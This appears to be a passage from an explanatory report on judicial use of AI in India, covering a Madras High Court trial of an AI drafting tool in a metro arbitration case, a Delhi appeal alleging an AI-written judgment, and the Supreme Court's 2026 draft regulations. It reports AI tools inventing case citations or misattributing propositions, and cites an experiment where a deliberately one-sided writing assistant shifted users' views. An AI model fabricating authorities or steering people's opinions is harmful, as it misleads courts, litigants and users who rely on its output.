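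The tool would also have had trouble with those arguments because it works only from uploaded documents. Someone would have to upload a transcript or written submissions, or add the oral arguments by hand. Lawyers often drop weak points or concede facts when a judge questions them. If CMRL's lawyer abandoned an objection at the hearing, a draft based on the written papers would still list it. The joint venture's lawyers would probably notice the mistake, since they would have been at the hearing.

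The lawyers' week with the tool was due to end about eight days before the final hearing. If they had reported that the tool could not read a volume of site diaries, Superlaw would have had little time to fix this.

### What is known of the outcome

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of what the lawyers told the judge after their week with the tool. There is also no public trace of the interaction log, the draft order, a final judgment, an appeal or a later case in which the court used Superlaw Courts. The court's own case records may well contain orders that no news site has covered.

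The absence of reports does not show whether the trial succeeded or failed. The judge may have postponed the hearings, as often happens in large commercial cases, or the parties may have settled. He may also have given a judgment that nobody reported. Or the lawyers may have found the tool so unreliable that the judge quietly dropped the plan.

Gammon India's latest accounts and Superlaw's claim of validation don't settle the matter either. The accounts don't name the clients challenging the company's awards, and the claim refers to January, before the hearings began.

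### Does the AI's influence end when the draft goes out?

Justice Venkatesh could stop using the tool once both sides had the draft and still use the corrected draft as the opening of his judgment. Software would then have helped choose which documents he read about first and how much space each one got.

A summary can do this even if every sentence in it is true. One accurate account of the metro dispute might begin with CMRL's show-cause notice to Gammon, then describe the departure of the Russian partner, Mosmetrostroy, in May 2015, and end with CMRL terminating the contract two months later. A reader would probably conclude that the contractor had failed. Another account might begin with Mosmetrostroy's complaint about payment and then describe its departure, which makes the departure look like a response to CMRL's conduct. The lawyers could check every date in both accounts and find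 no errors.

In a Section 34 case, the judge is not supposed to decide afresh who was to blame, so this kind of framing may do less harm than it would in an ordinary trial. The description of the award matters more, because the judge has to decide whether the arbitrators' view was a possible one. If the tribunal gave three reasons for awarding the cost of idle machinery and the draft mentioned only the weakest, the award would look less reasonable than it is.

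Experiments in other settings suggest that people give too much weight to a machine's output. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. They were more likely than people without the aid to miss events it failed to flag, and they followed some of its wrong advice even though other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

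In a later experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a survey afterwards also leaned towards it.

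Neither experiment involved a judge reading a draft that two opposing legal teams had corrected. Judges also have far more practice at resisting a one-sided account, and Justice Venkatesh knew which part of the text the tool had helped to write. The experiments make some influence plausible but can't show how large it would be in a case like this.

Human-written text can have a similar effect. In *DJO v DJP* (2025), Singapore's Court of Appeal agreed that an arbitral award about an Indian freight railway should be set aside. At least 212 of its 451 paragraphs came from awards in two related arbitrations, and the court thought a fair-minded observer would suspect that the arbitrators had not approached the new case with an open mind. The Madras draft would be safer in two respects, since it was to be written for the case at hand and both sides would see it before the decision.

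Judges can't avoid summaries altogether. Without the AI draft, Justice Venkatesh would probably have started from the two sides' own written submissions. Those are openly partisan, and a judge reads CMRL's chronology with suspicion because he knows CMRL wrote it. A draft that both sides have approved looks neutral, so he has less reason to wonder what it leaves out.

He would also have heard several days of argument and could open the original documents at any time, which should weaken any first impression the draft had made. Reliance on AI would end as a matter of procedure. Its influence would probably shrink, but there is no reason to think it would stop on the day the draft went out.

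### What the opposing lawyers would miss

The parties' check is still a good safeguard, because each side's lawyers have every reason to object to mistakes that hurt their client. But having two sides doesn't mean that every sentence gets two careful checks. Suppose a draft contains 20 mistakes, of which eight hurt CMRL, eight hurt the joint venture and four have no obvious effect on either. If each side finds three quarters of the mistakes that hurt it and ignores the rest, they will find 6 + 6 = 12 and leave eight. If both sides looked equally hard for every mistake, and each independently had the same three-in-four chance of finding it, the number left would be:

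20 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.25

Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, so some would report a mistake that helped their own client, but they are much less likely to look for one.

As in the week's trial, the lawyers are also unlikely to notice that a document is missing if both sides have forgotten it. Some omissions might suit both sides. The Arbitration and Conciliation Act lets a court set aside an award if it finds that fraud or corruption affected the making of the award. If a file contained signs that both parties had hidden something from the arbitrators, neither would complain that the summary had left those signs out. Nothing suggests this happened in the Chennai cases, but a court that relies on the parties to check its facts has no protection against such an omission.

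The check is also limited to those who receive the draft. In the published extracts, the court promises it to "both sides" and doesn't mention the three banks that SupremeToday lists as having a stake in the cases. A mistake about a bank guarantee might matter more to a bank than to CMRL or the joint venture.

Checking also costs money. If a draft contains 400 factual statements and a lawyer spends five minutes comparing each with its source, the work takes about 33 hours. This would catch wrong dates and distorted quotations. To find omissions, someone might have to read the whole record. At one minute a page, 12,000 pages would take 200 hours, or five working weeks.

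With an award of hundreds of crores at stake, even 200 hours of a lawyer's time would be worth paying for. The same work would be much harder to justify in a case like the railway ballast dispute, where the whole contract was worth about Rs 1.55 crore. A person without a lawyer might not manage it at all. SupremeToday mentions smaller litigants' access to such tools as an unsolved problem, but access would be of limited use to someone who couldn't afford to check the tool's output.

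An unequal check could be worse than no check. If a railway's legal department sends back 60 corrections and a small contractor sends back two, the final text will probably favour the railway, but both parties will appear to have approved it. The judge could reduce the harm by stating that a party does not admit a sentence is true by leaving it uncorrected. The published extracts from the January order contain no such rule.

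### The Delhi judgment that may have used AI

In the Delhi appeal over airline tickets, the losing party learned of the possible use of AI only by reading the judgment. ABS Tour and Travels, a tour operator, had booked 640 seats between Delhi and Goa for the festive season in April 2023, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court to examine Akasa Air's claim of AI use*. The airline, Akasa Air, cancelled the booking. Asianet Newsable reported that the airline argued that the operator had not paid the required deposit and that the airline had refunded the money. On 24 February 2026 a district judge ordered the airline's parent company to pay Rs 1.088 crore for lost profits.

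The company appealed, and two judges of the Delhi High Court dealt with the appeal in a three-page order of 30 April, *SNV Aviation Pvt Ltd versus ABS Tour and Travels* (2026). The court accepted something quite different from what the airline's side alleged.

| What the airline's side alleged | How the High Court responded in April |
|---|---|
| The district judge used AI to draft the judgment | The text gives that impression at first sight, but this needs further examination |
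| The judgment credits real cases with legal propositions that don't exist | This is a matter of concern if it is true |
| The judge used AI to explain why the airline's precedents didn't apply | The style of these passages adds to the impression, but the point remains open |
| The award treats all the ticket revenue as lost profit | The court agreed that this "obviously" could not be right |

The airline's lawyers supported the second allegation with a table of Supreme Court cases and the propositions they said the district judge had wrongly attributed to each case. The High Court looked at the table but did not rule on whether it was correct.

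Asianet Newsable's coverage went further than the order. It reported that the bench had called the attribution of non-existent propositions a matter of concern, but omitted the "if" that made the judges' statement conditional. It also reported that several AI-detection tools had flagged parts of the judgment as entirely AI-generated. The High Court's order doesn't mention those tools, and it was right not to rely on them, since such software can misclassify formal human writing as AI-generated.

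The court suspended the judgment on condition that the company deposit Rs 20 lakh (a lakh is 100,000) by 30 May. It did not find, in doing so, that the judge had used AI. It ordered the suspension after discussing both the drafting and the damages, and the mistake over damages was the clearer of the two. The Rs 1.088 crore was the price of 640 tickets at Rs 17,000 each with no costs deducted, which is revenue rather than profit. The court also called for the trial record and set the next hearing for 20 August 2026. No result of that hearing seems to be public.

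A false proposition attached to a real case is harder to spot than an invented case. A quick search will reveal an invented case, but here it would find a genuine Supreme Court judgment, and someone would have to read the judgment to discover that it didn't support the point.

The Supreme Court has dealt more firmly with invented cases. In July 2026 it quashed an order of the National Company Law Tribunal, which hears company and insolvency disputes, because the tribunal had relied on non-existent citations. Mohanty (2026) reports in *SC calls for zero tolerance on fake AI verdicts* that the citations appeared to have come from AI tools. The court found that these citations were fake, whereas the false propositions in the Delhi appeal were still an allegation.

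The Madras plan should make such mistakes less likely, since the tool is not supposed to deal with the law and the judge was to write the legal reasons himself. Some risk remains because the draft was to include the lawyers' arguments, in which lawyers cite cases. If CMRL's written submissions cited a Supreme Court judgment for something that isn't in it, an accurate summary would repeat the mistake as part of CMRL's argument. The tool could not check the citation unless someone had also uploaded the judgment. The joint venture's lawyers would have reason to object, but the judge would still need to read the case.

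The two cases differ most in when the parties learned that AI was being used. The airline's side had to infer it from the wording of the judgment after losing, and then pay for an appeal and a deposit. In Chennai, both sides knew about the tool before there was a draft, and the judge promised them a chance to correct the draft before he decided.

### A list of facts that nobody disputes

Supreme Court Justice K.V. Viswanathan suggested a narrower use of AI at the 2026 Gujarat arbitration event where he described his mistranslated judgment. According to Bar and Bench, he said courts and arbitral tribunals could explore having AI prepare a statement of undisputed facts in fact-heavy cases. The parties could then verify it. He warned that AI could fabricate legal authorities and put confidential material at risk, and said nobody could delegate responsibility for the reasoning or the final award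 to a machine.

The Madras draft was to include disputed evidence and both sides' arguments. Justice Viswanathan's list would leave those out, which makes it much easier to check. If either side objects to a sentence, the court can take it off the list. In the metro dispute, the list could give the dates of the contracts, Mosmetrostroy's departure and the termination, but not why the company left.

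Identifying undisputed facts still takes some care. Under India's rules of civil procedure, a court may treat a fact as admitted if the other side doesn't specifically deny it in its pleadings. If the joint venture denied in a footnote that it had received a warning letter, and the software missed the footnote, the list would show the letter's receipt as agreed, and a lawyer in a hurry might fail to correct it. A court could prevent this by requiring each side to mark every item "agreed" or "not agreed", so that failing to object to an item never counted as agreeing to it.

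A list of agreed facts can also be one-sided, for example if it includes ten undisputed facts that help CMRL and only two that help the joint venture. But the joint venture could propose more facts, and something important is harder to hide in a short list than in a long narrative.

Justice Viswanathan's suggestion would be most useful during the arbitration, while the arbitrators are still deciding the facts. If the Chennai tribunal had attached a list agreed by both sides to its award, Justice Venkatesh could have started from that list years later, and the AI draft would have had less to cover.

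## The Supreme Court's draft rules of June 2026 applied to the Madras trial

When Justice Venkatesh allowed the trial of Superlaw Courts in January 2026, India had no national rules on how judges could use AI. The Supreme Court's AI committee published its draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026, on 3 June. The draft came too late to govern the Madras trial, but it gives a good idea of what another judge would have to do differently to repeat the trial.

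### When the rules would take effect

The draft contains 57 regulations. The committee first asked for comments by 20 June, then extended the deadline to 15 July, according to the notices in the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026).

The regulations would cover every Indian court, as well as tribunals and statutory commissions that decide disputes. The Chief Justice of India would set the start date for the Supreme Court, and the Chief Justice of each High Court would set it for that court and the courts below it. The regulations would not bind Justice Venkatesh until the Chief Justice of the Madras High Court issued a notification.

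The Supreme Court's rules still seem to be a draft as of early December 2026. The Hindi newspaper Jagran called them draft rules in an article of 24 November on AI in Indian courts. On 30 November, Bar and Bench reported that Justice Pratibha Singh of the Delhi High Court had described the Supreme Court's 2026 regulations as a foundation for adopting AI. Her description could suggest that the rules are final, but the article mentions no notification. No High Court seems to have announced a starting date for them either.

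The Supreme Court's power to impose such rules on a High Court is doubtful. Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court regulate its own procedure, while the High Courts have separate powers over theirs. Mishra, Narain and colleagues, in *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a submission from Jawaharlal Nehru University, object that the draft never identifies the legal power behind it. Dave (2026) also raises the question in *Whether Draft AI Rules Apply To High Courts*, but calls the instinct behind the draft sound.

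The objection is a good one, because the draft would create an "Apex Body" at the Supreme Court to set minimum standards for all courts, yet a High Court that never issued a notification could presumably ignore them. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court make binding rules only for itself and offer the High Courts a model to adopt, as its e-Committee did for live-streaming hearings. The Madras High Court could then use the same text under its own powers.

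### Stricter rules in other High Courts

Several High Courts issued their own instructions in 2026, generally more cautious than the Madras order. Gujarat's policy, issued on 4 April, bars AI from decision-making, adjudication and the preparation of judgments, according to Prasad (2026) in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*. It allows AI for administration, translation, and help with drafting and research. Permitted drafting presumably excludes court orders, because Bar & Bench's *Gujarat High Court bans use of AI by judges, court staff* lists drafting them among the forbidden uses. Judges and court officers are personally liable for any AI-assisted output.

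According to the text on TaxGuru, the policy describes itself as "ultra-strict" and aims to keep AI out of evaluating evidence. A court under that policy could probably still use Superlaw Courts to find a letter. It would find it much harder to justify an AI-assisted draft of the facts, evidence and tribunal findings, particularly if the judge planned to use the draft in his judgment.

The Gujarat policy might not have applied to Justice Venkatesh, however. It covers "judicial officers" and High Court staff, and in India "judicial officers" usually means district court judges. The Kerala policy of 2025 also left out High Court judges.

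Gujarat's Chief Justice, Sunita Agarwal, defended the policy in May at a conference session on where courts could safely introduce AI first. According to LiveLaw, she said the policy was meant to prevent anything that might erode public trust or make decision-making vulnerable.

The Punjab and Haryana High Court acted two days after Gujarat. ThePrint's *Punjab and Haryana HC bars judicial officers from using AI tools* (2026) describes a letter telling district judges not to use tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to write judgments or do legal research. Any violation "will be viewed seriously", according to the passage Siasat quotes. Justice Chitkara of the same High Court quoted ChatGPT in a bail order in 2023.

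In June the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh warned its judicial officers against relying on unverified precedents and AI-generated research. The court held that the judge who writes an order is solely responsible for its accuracy (Verma, 2026, *HC cautions Judicial Officers against blind reliance on AI, unverified citations*).

Much of this concerns invented case law, which is a minor risk for a tool that searches only the parties' documents. A ban on AI legal research would barely affect Superlaw Courts, but a ban on AI-written judgments might apply to the Madras draft. The Madras High Court doesn't seem to have published an AI policy, so the January order, which covers one batch of cases, is the only public guide to its approach.

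### What the Madras trial already does

The trial is consistent with the main principles of the draft regulations. Most of the differences concern who has to give permission and where the documents go.

| Regulation | What it would require | How the Madras trial compares |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 20(1)(b) | A human judge decides, and no finding rests on AI alone | Fits: the judge alone was to decide |
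| 8(3) | Users take reasonable care to verify AI output | Fits: both sides were to check the draft |
| 19(1)(d) | Courts may use AI to summarise documents, with prior written approval | The use fits, but there is no sign of an approval |
| 20(1)(d) | No AI scoring of a party's or witness's credibility | Fits: the working note rules out any view on credibility |
| 43(1) | The court tells the parties when AI materially assists it | Fits: both sides saw a demonstration |
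| 35 | An impact assessment comes before approval | The working note covers only part of this |
| 46(1) | A private supplier needs prior written approval | No sign of one |
| 48(1) | Sensitive data needs written authorisation before it leaves the court's systems | Unclear, because the location of the servers is undisclosed |
| 36(3) | Nobody uses the output of controlled testing in a real decision | Conflicts, if the trial counts as such a test |
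| 20(1)(i) | No AI use may compromise the confidentiality of deliberations | May conflict with the public log |

The permission to summarise documents doesn't clearly extend to the draft order. Regulation 19 lists summarisation and legal research, and lets software fill in standard forms such as summonses, but it doesn't mention drafting an account of a case's facts and arguments. The list is illustrative, so this omission doesn't rule drafting out, but a cautious court would ask for separate approval, and the authority would have to record its reasons for granting or refusing it.

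In Chennai, the opposing lawyers were to check the draft. Regulation 19 requires officers nominated by the court to supervise and verify, so one of them would have to check the draft too. This could help catch mistakes that neither side has a reason to report, provided the officer had time to look beyond the cited pages.

The opening words of regulation 19(1) require supervision and verification for every use on the list. Mishra and colleagues therefore seem to misread the draft when they complain that it requires human oversight for litigant chatbots but not for document summarisation. They are right that the draft sets no standard for how thorough the verification must be.

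The weaker point is an exception in regulation 8(3), which lets the responsible officer skip verification after recording reasons in writing. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India’s Draft Regulations*, published by the Alternative Law Forum, want the regulations to specify the limited grounds for doing so. It is hard to think of a good reason to skip verification in a case like the metro dispute. If nobody had time to check the draft, the judge could decide the case without it.

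The regulations would require more disclosure from the lawyers than the January order did. For example, if CMRL's lawyers used Superlaw Courts to prepare a chronology during their week with the tool and then filed it, Regulation 43(3) would require them to attach a declaration that AI had helped. The court would have to declare its own use on another form. Nobody outside the committee can judge how burdensome this would be, because the published draft omits both forms.

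Regulation 20(1)(e) could also cause unexpected trouble, because it forbids any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system that may materially affect a party's rights. The draft defines explainability as the ability to give an understandable account of the reasoning, factors and weightings behind an output. A language model can write a plausible explanation of why it left a letter out of a summary, but that explanation may have little to do with the calculations that produced the summary.

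Read strictly, the rule would exclude almost every language model, which can't be the intention because the same draft permits AI summaries. A more sensible test would be whether the tool shows its search terms, the excerpts it found and the source page for each statement. Superlaw Courts reportedly shows at least the source pages. The committee should clarify the rule in the draft itself, since a court has no power to make exceptions to regulation 20.

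### Permissions a judge would need first

In January one judge effectively chose the tool, with the lawyers' agreement. Under the draft, the High Court's AI committee would make that choice. The committee would include at least three judges and a senior member of a new AI secretariat, and its chair would need at least five years' experience as a judge of that court.

The committee could approve a tool only after a "Technical and Ethical Impact Assessment". This would have to cover how the system works, its training data, its risks of error and hallucination, its security, the arrangements for human review and what happens if it causes harm. The working note describes the steps Superlaw Courts follows, but the published descriptions of the tool don't identify its language model or the data used to train that model.

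The draft rules allow a fast route, with a decision within thirty days, only for administrative tools that resemble an approved product, use none of the parties' personal data and don't affect how a court decides cases. Software that summarises evidence for a judge would almost certainly have to take the slow route.

Superlaw would then need approval as a private supplier. The court would examine its technical ability, data security and finances, and the contract would have to include a long list of terms. Several of them address gaps in what the public knows about the Madras trial:

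- Superlaw could not use court data to retrain or adjust a model without the AI committee's written approval.
- It would have to document the model's architecture and training data completely.
- The court's AI secretariat could inspect the system and its data.
- The software would have to run on the court's premises or on a "sovereign cloud" if it processed sensitive judicial data.
- The contract would have to settle who pays if a data breach or mistake harms a litigant.

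A party in the metro dispute would have good reason to welcome the ban on retraining. A small company that rents its language model from a large one could find the documentation requirement impossible to meet, because the large company may treat its training data as a trade secret. Even freely available models often come without a full account of their training data. A court that enforced the requirement literally might find very few suppliers.

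The rule on sending data outside the court would apply to most files, because "sensitive judicial data" includes information that identifies a party, witness or lawyer. A construction record is full of engineers' names and signatures. An "external system" is any server or software that the court doesn't own, manage or directly control. If Superlaw ran the tool on its own servers, the court would need written authorisation before anyone uploaded the metro papers.

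These requirements would slow down experiments considerably. They would also settle questions that a judge can't easily investigate during an afternoon's demonstration, such as whether the supplier can read the documents. The lawyers could reasonably test whether the tool finds the right letter, but not whether it is secure.

The draft rules would give a court a year to review any system already in use when they took effect, and wouldn't automatically make that use unlawful. The review would cover Superlaw Courts if the Madras High Court were still using it at that point.

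### Testing a tool in a live case

Regulation 36 would let an AI committee order a controlled test of a tool before approving it for full use. The test would have to be isolated from the court's main systems, have a time limit, and use documented measures such as accuracy and reliability. Regulation 36(3) would bar anyone from using the test's output in an actual judicial or administrative decision.

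The "controlled trial" in Madras, as Bar and Bench called it, took place in a live case with no published measures of success. If the joint venture's lawyers had used the tool during their week to find a forgotten site diary showing that machines stood idle, they would have wanted to cite it at the final hearing.

It isn't clear whether regulation 36(3) would prevent this. The diary was already in the record, so the lawyers could argue that they were citing evidence, not the tool's output. But they would not have found the diary without that output, and it might then have affected the judge's decision. It would be absurd to make them ignore a genuine document because of the software that found it.

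The AI-assisted draft is a clearer problem. The judge was going to read it before deciding the case, so if he thought the tool was still being tested, he would be using test output in the way the regulation forbids.

Mishra and colleagues see a contradiction in the regulation. Software is tested in real conditions to discover whether it causes errors or disruption, yet the rule states that the test will have no effect on the court. They recommend that, if live testing goes ahead, the regulations state that some risk remains and specify who is liable for any harm.

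A court could avoid the conflict by testing the tool on a closed case. It could load an old arbitration file, ask the tool the questions that mattered in that dispute, and compare the answers with the judgment and the lawyers' chronologies. If the tool missed a document, nobody would lose money. But the lawyers might look for mistakes less carefully without a client who had hundreds of crores at stake. Somebody would also have to pay them for the work.

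Controlled testing is also optional. The committee "may" order it "in suitable cases", but it could approve a tool based on the impact assessment alone. The restriction on test output wouldn't then apply. This gives courts an incentive to skip testing, because they could use the software in a real case sooner.

A trial like the one in Chennai would be better run under regulation 56, which lets a Chief Justice relax most of the rules for a particular court, system or set of circumstances, as long as the change respects the draft's general principles. The Chief Justice of the Madras High Court could allow a live test with both sides' consent and give written reasons, but could not relax regulation 20, which matters for the log.

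### The judge's questions and the public log

Justice Venkatesh ordered a public link to show how the lawyers and the court had used the tool. Regulation 20(1)(i) bars any use of AI that "may compromise the confidentiality of judicial deliberations" or the independence of the decision-making process. If the linked log included his questions, it could reveal which issue worried him before he had made up his mind.

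A critic of the log could argue that typing a question into Superlaw Courts is like sending a note to a law clerk, which courts would normally keep private. Because of the word "may", the critic would have to show only a risk to confidentiality. If the ban covers the log, the judge can't waive it even if he is willing to publish his own questions, because under the draft no authority may relax the prohibitions in regulation 20.

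The opposite reading is at least as natural, because the regulation restricts how a court uses AI, and a judge who publishes his questions is choosing to disclose part of his own work. A judge sitting alone also has no colleagues on the bench whose private views the log could expose. The draft requires courts to tell the parties about AI assistance and lists transparency among its general principles.

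Keeping the log secret could be a worse breach than publishing it. If Superlaw's employees could read the judge's questions on the company's servers but the parties could not, his thinking would be exposed to a private business, and the losing side could not check what he had asked. Any court that used the tool would need to block the company's access, whether or not it published the log.

Mishra and colleagues propose a narrower form of disclosure. Litigants would learn that the judge had consulted AI, what kind of output it gave, and whether the judge followed it. The judge wouldn't have to justify departing from the output. In Madras, the public link could show the lawyers' queries but only the number and dates of the judge's queries. The court could keep the wording of his queries under seal for an appeal. This would keep his thinking private while preserving the evidence in case a party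 later alleged bias.

One added sentence allowing a court to publish a record of AI use after judgment could fix the ambiguity before the regulations become final. Without it, a cautious judge might decide that keeping no log is safest, which would work against the transparency the rules are supposed to encourage.

### Should courts presume that AI is worth using?

The most disputed part of the draft is its promotion of AI adoption. Regulation 16 directs every court to "actively seek opportunities" to use AI that demonstrably improves access to justice, reduces delays or makes administration more efficient. It creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption "unless proved otherwise", and a court that restricts or refuses a tool must give written reasons. Regulation 17, headed "Innovation over Restraint", favours adoption when other things are equal.

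Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want the Supreme Court to remove regulation 16. They argue that the regulation reverses the normal burden of proof for a risky technology, whose supporters should first have to show that a court needs it and that it works. They call for a study of how courts already use AI, followed by pilots in a few courts and an independent assessment.

Mishra and colleagues make a similar objection and add that the draft never explains what problem it is meant to solve. They note that the judiciary has published no evaluation of SUVAS, SUPACE or its other tools, so outsiders can't tell how often those tools make mistakes. This is probably the best argument against the presumption, because a court that hasn't measured how well its current software works has little basis for assuming that the next product will be better.

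The critics overstate how easily the presumption would let a tool through. Every tool would still need written approval after an impact assessment. Mishra and colleagues write that restricting AI requires written reasons while adopting it doesn't, but for uses outside the standard list the authority would have to record its reasons for approving or refusing. The word "demonstrably" also puts some burden on the supplier. Superlaw has published no accuracy test, so it would struggle to show that its tool belongs in the favoured category.

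They also worry that a Chief Justice could relax the ban on predicting the outcomes of disputes, because the ban is in regulation 16 and not among the absolute prohibitions in regulation 20. This seems unlikely, since regulation 56 forbids any relaxation that violates the general principles in Chapter II, which includes regulation 16. Moving the ban to regulation 20, as they suggest, would still remove any doubt.

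The presumption could matter in a close case. If a committee found that a tool saved lawyers many hours but missed one relevant letter in twenty, regulation 17 would nudge the committee towards approval. That might be harmless for ordinary scheduling, but it is the wrong default for a Section 34 case, where much can depend on one letter.

The draft's optimism has some merit, because refusing a useful tool also has drawbacks. Chambers connects the draft to a backlog of more than 93,000 cases. CMRL ended Gammon's contract in 2015 but was still in court over it in 2026. AI wouldn't have removed most of that delay. Even so, it would be unfair for a committee to consider only the software's mistakes and ignore the time and mistakes of a manual search.

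Other commentators have been more favourable. Takshashila, a policy research institution, praises the separate lists of permitted and prohibited uses because they give courts, litigants and suppliers a readable guide. SFLC.in (2026), a digital rights group, welcomed the attempt to create a comprehensive framework. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* presents the draft rules as an answer to the different approaches of Kerala and Gujarat, although they would resolve those differences only if both High Courts adopted them.

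Regulation 38 requires courts to conduct an audit in-house at least once a year, without sharing source code, algorithms or data with an outside auditor. Takshashila agrees with Mishra and colleagues that audits should be independent, with protection for confidential information. They are right, because few courts employ people who could properly test a language model, and the staff who recommended a product may be reluctant to report that it doesn't work.

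### Government software or private software?

A government agency could also build software of this kind. On 31 July 2026, Arjun Ram Meghwal, the junior law minister, told the lower house of parliament that the National Informatics Centre (NIC) was piloting two tools for judges. *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (IANS, 2026) identifies one as the Legal Research Analysis Assistant (LegRAA). The other, Digital Courts 2.1, shows a judge's case information on one screen and offers dictation and translation.

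Neither seems to be a direct replacement for Superlaw Courts, which has to find particular passages in boxes of exhibits. The closest official equivalent is SUPACE, which according to Jagran was still experimental in November 2026, more than five years after its launch. A judge hearing a difficult arbitration today would have good reason to look at private products.

Limited funding may explain part of the delay. The current phase of the national eCourts project sets aside Rs 53.57 crore for AI and other emerging technology, about a tenth of the value Gammon put on its single award against CMRL.

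Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R argue for public tools from the NIC, universities and publicly funded research institutes. They fear a gradual "corporate capture" in which judges still sign judgments but depend on companies for research, transcription and document analysis. A court that has loaded thousands of case files into a supplier's system could find it hard to leave, especially if the supplier raised its prices or went out of business.

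Public ownership creates a different problem here, because the NIC belongs to the central government, which also owns half of CMRL. If the joint venture's lawyers had to search for weaknesses in CMRL's case on an NIC system, they could fairly ask who could see their searches. The Madras trial used a company with no obvious connection to either side. A government tool would need strong barriers to keep ministries out, since they are often litigants themselves.

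Courts that build their own software also have trouble judging it impartially. Under the draft, two committees of the Apex Body would develop and deploy AI tools, while the Apex Body itself would set the standards and could approve systems. Mishra and colleagues want to separate these jobs. Buying software from a private company would partly separate them, since a court can reject a supplier's product more easily than one its own judges have worked on for three years.

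Justice Singh called for dedicated court platforms, which would keep confidential files out of public AI services. Either approach is compatible with that proposal. A court could run a private company's software on its own computers, much as the draft's contract terms require. The company would supply the program and updates but have no routine access to the documents.

A dedicated platform could still give inaccurate answers. According to Bar and Bench, Justice Singh herself described a tax case in which the department's order cited four or five judicial decisions, three of them fictitious. A language model can invent a decision or miss a letter in the metro record just as easily on a court's own server, so a court would still need to test the search and keep a human check.

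For document search, it would probably be most practical for the court to control the servers and let several suppliers, including the NIC, compete. Suppliers could run their tools on the same closed arbitration file, with scans as bad as those in a real case, and an outside auditor could count the documents each tool missed. The court should also insist on being able to export its files and logs in an ordinary format, so that it could change suppliers without starting again.

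Courts can't wait indefinitely for a perfect AI system, because judges are already using flawed ones. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R cite a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44% of the judges who responded used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% had received any training or information about AI. A judge who has thousands of pages to read and no approved tool may be tempted to paste some of them into a public chatbot without keeping a log or telling the parties.
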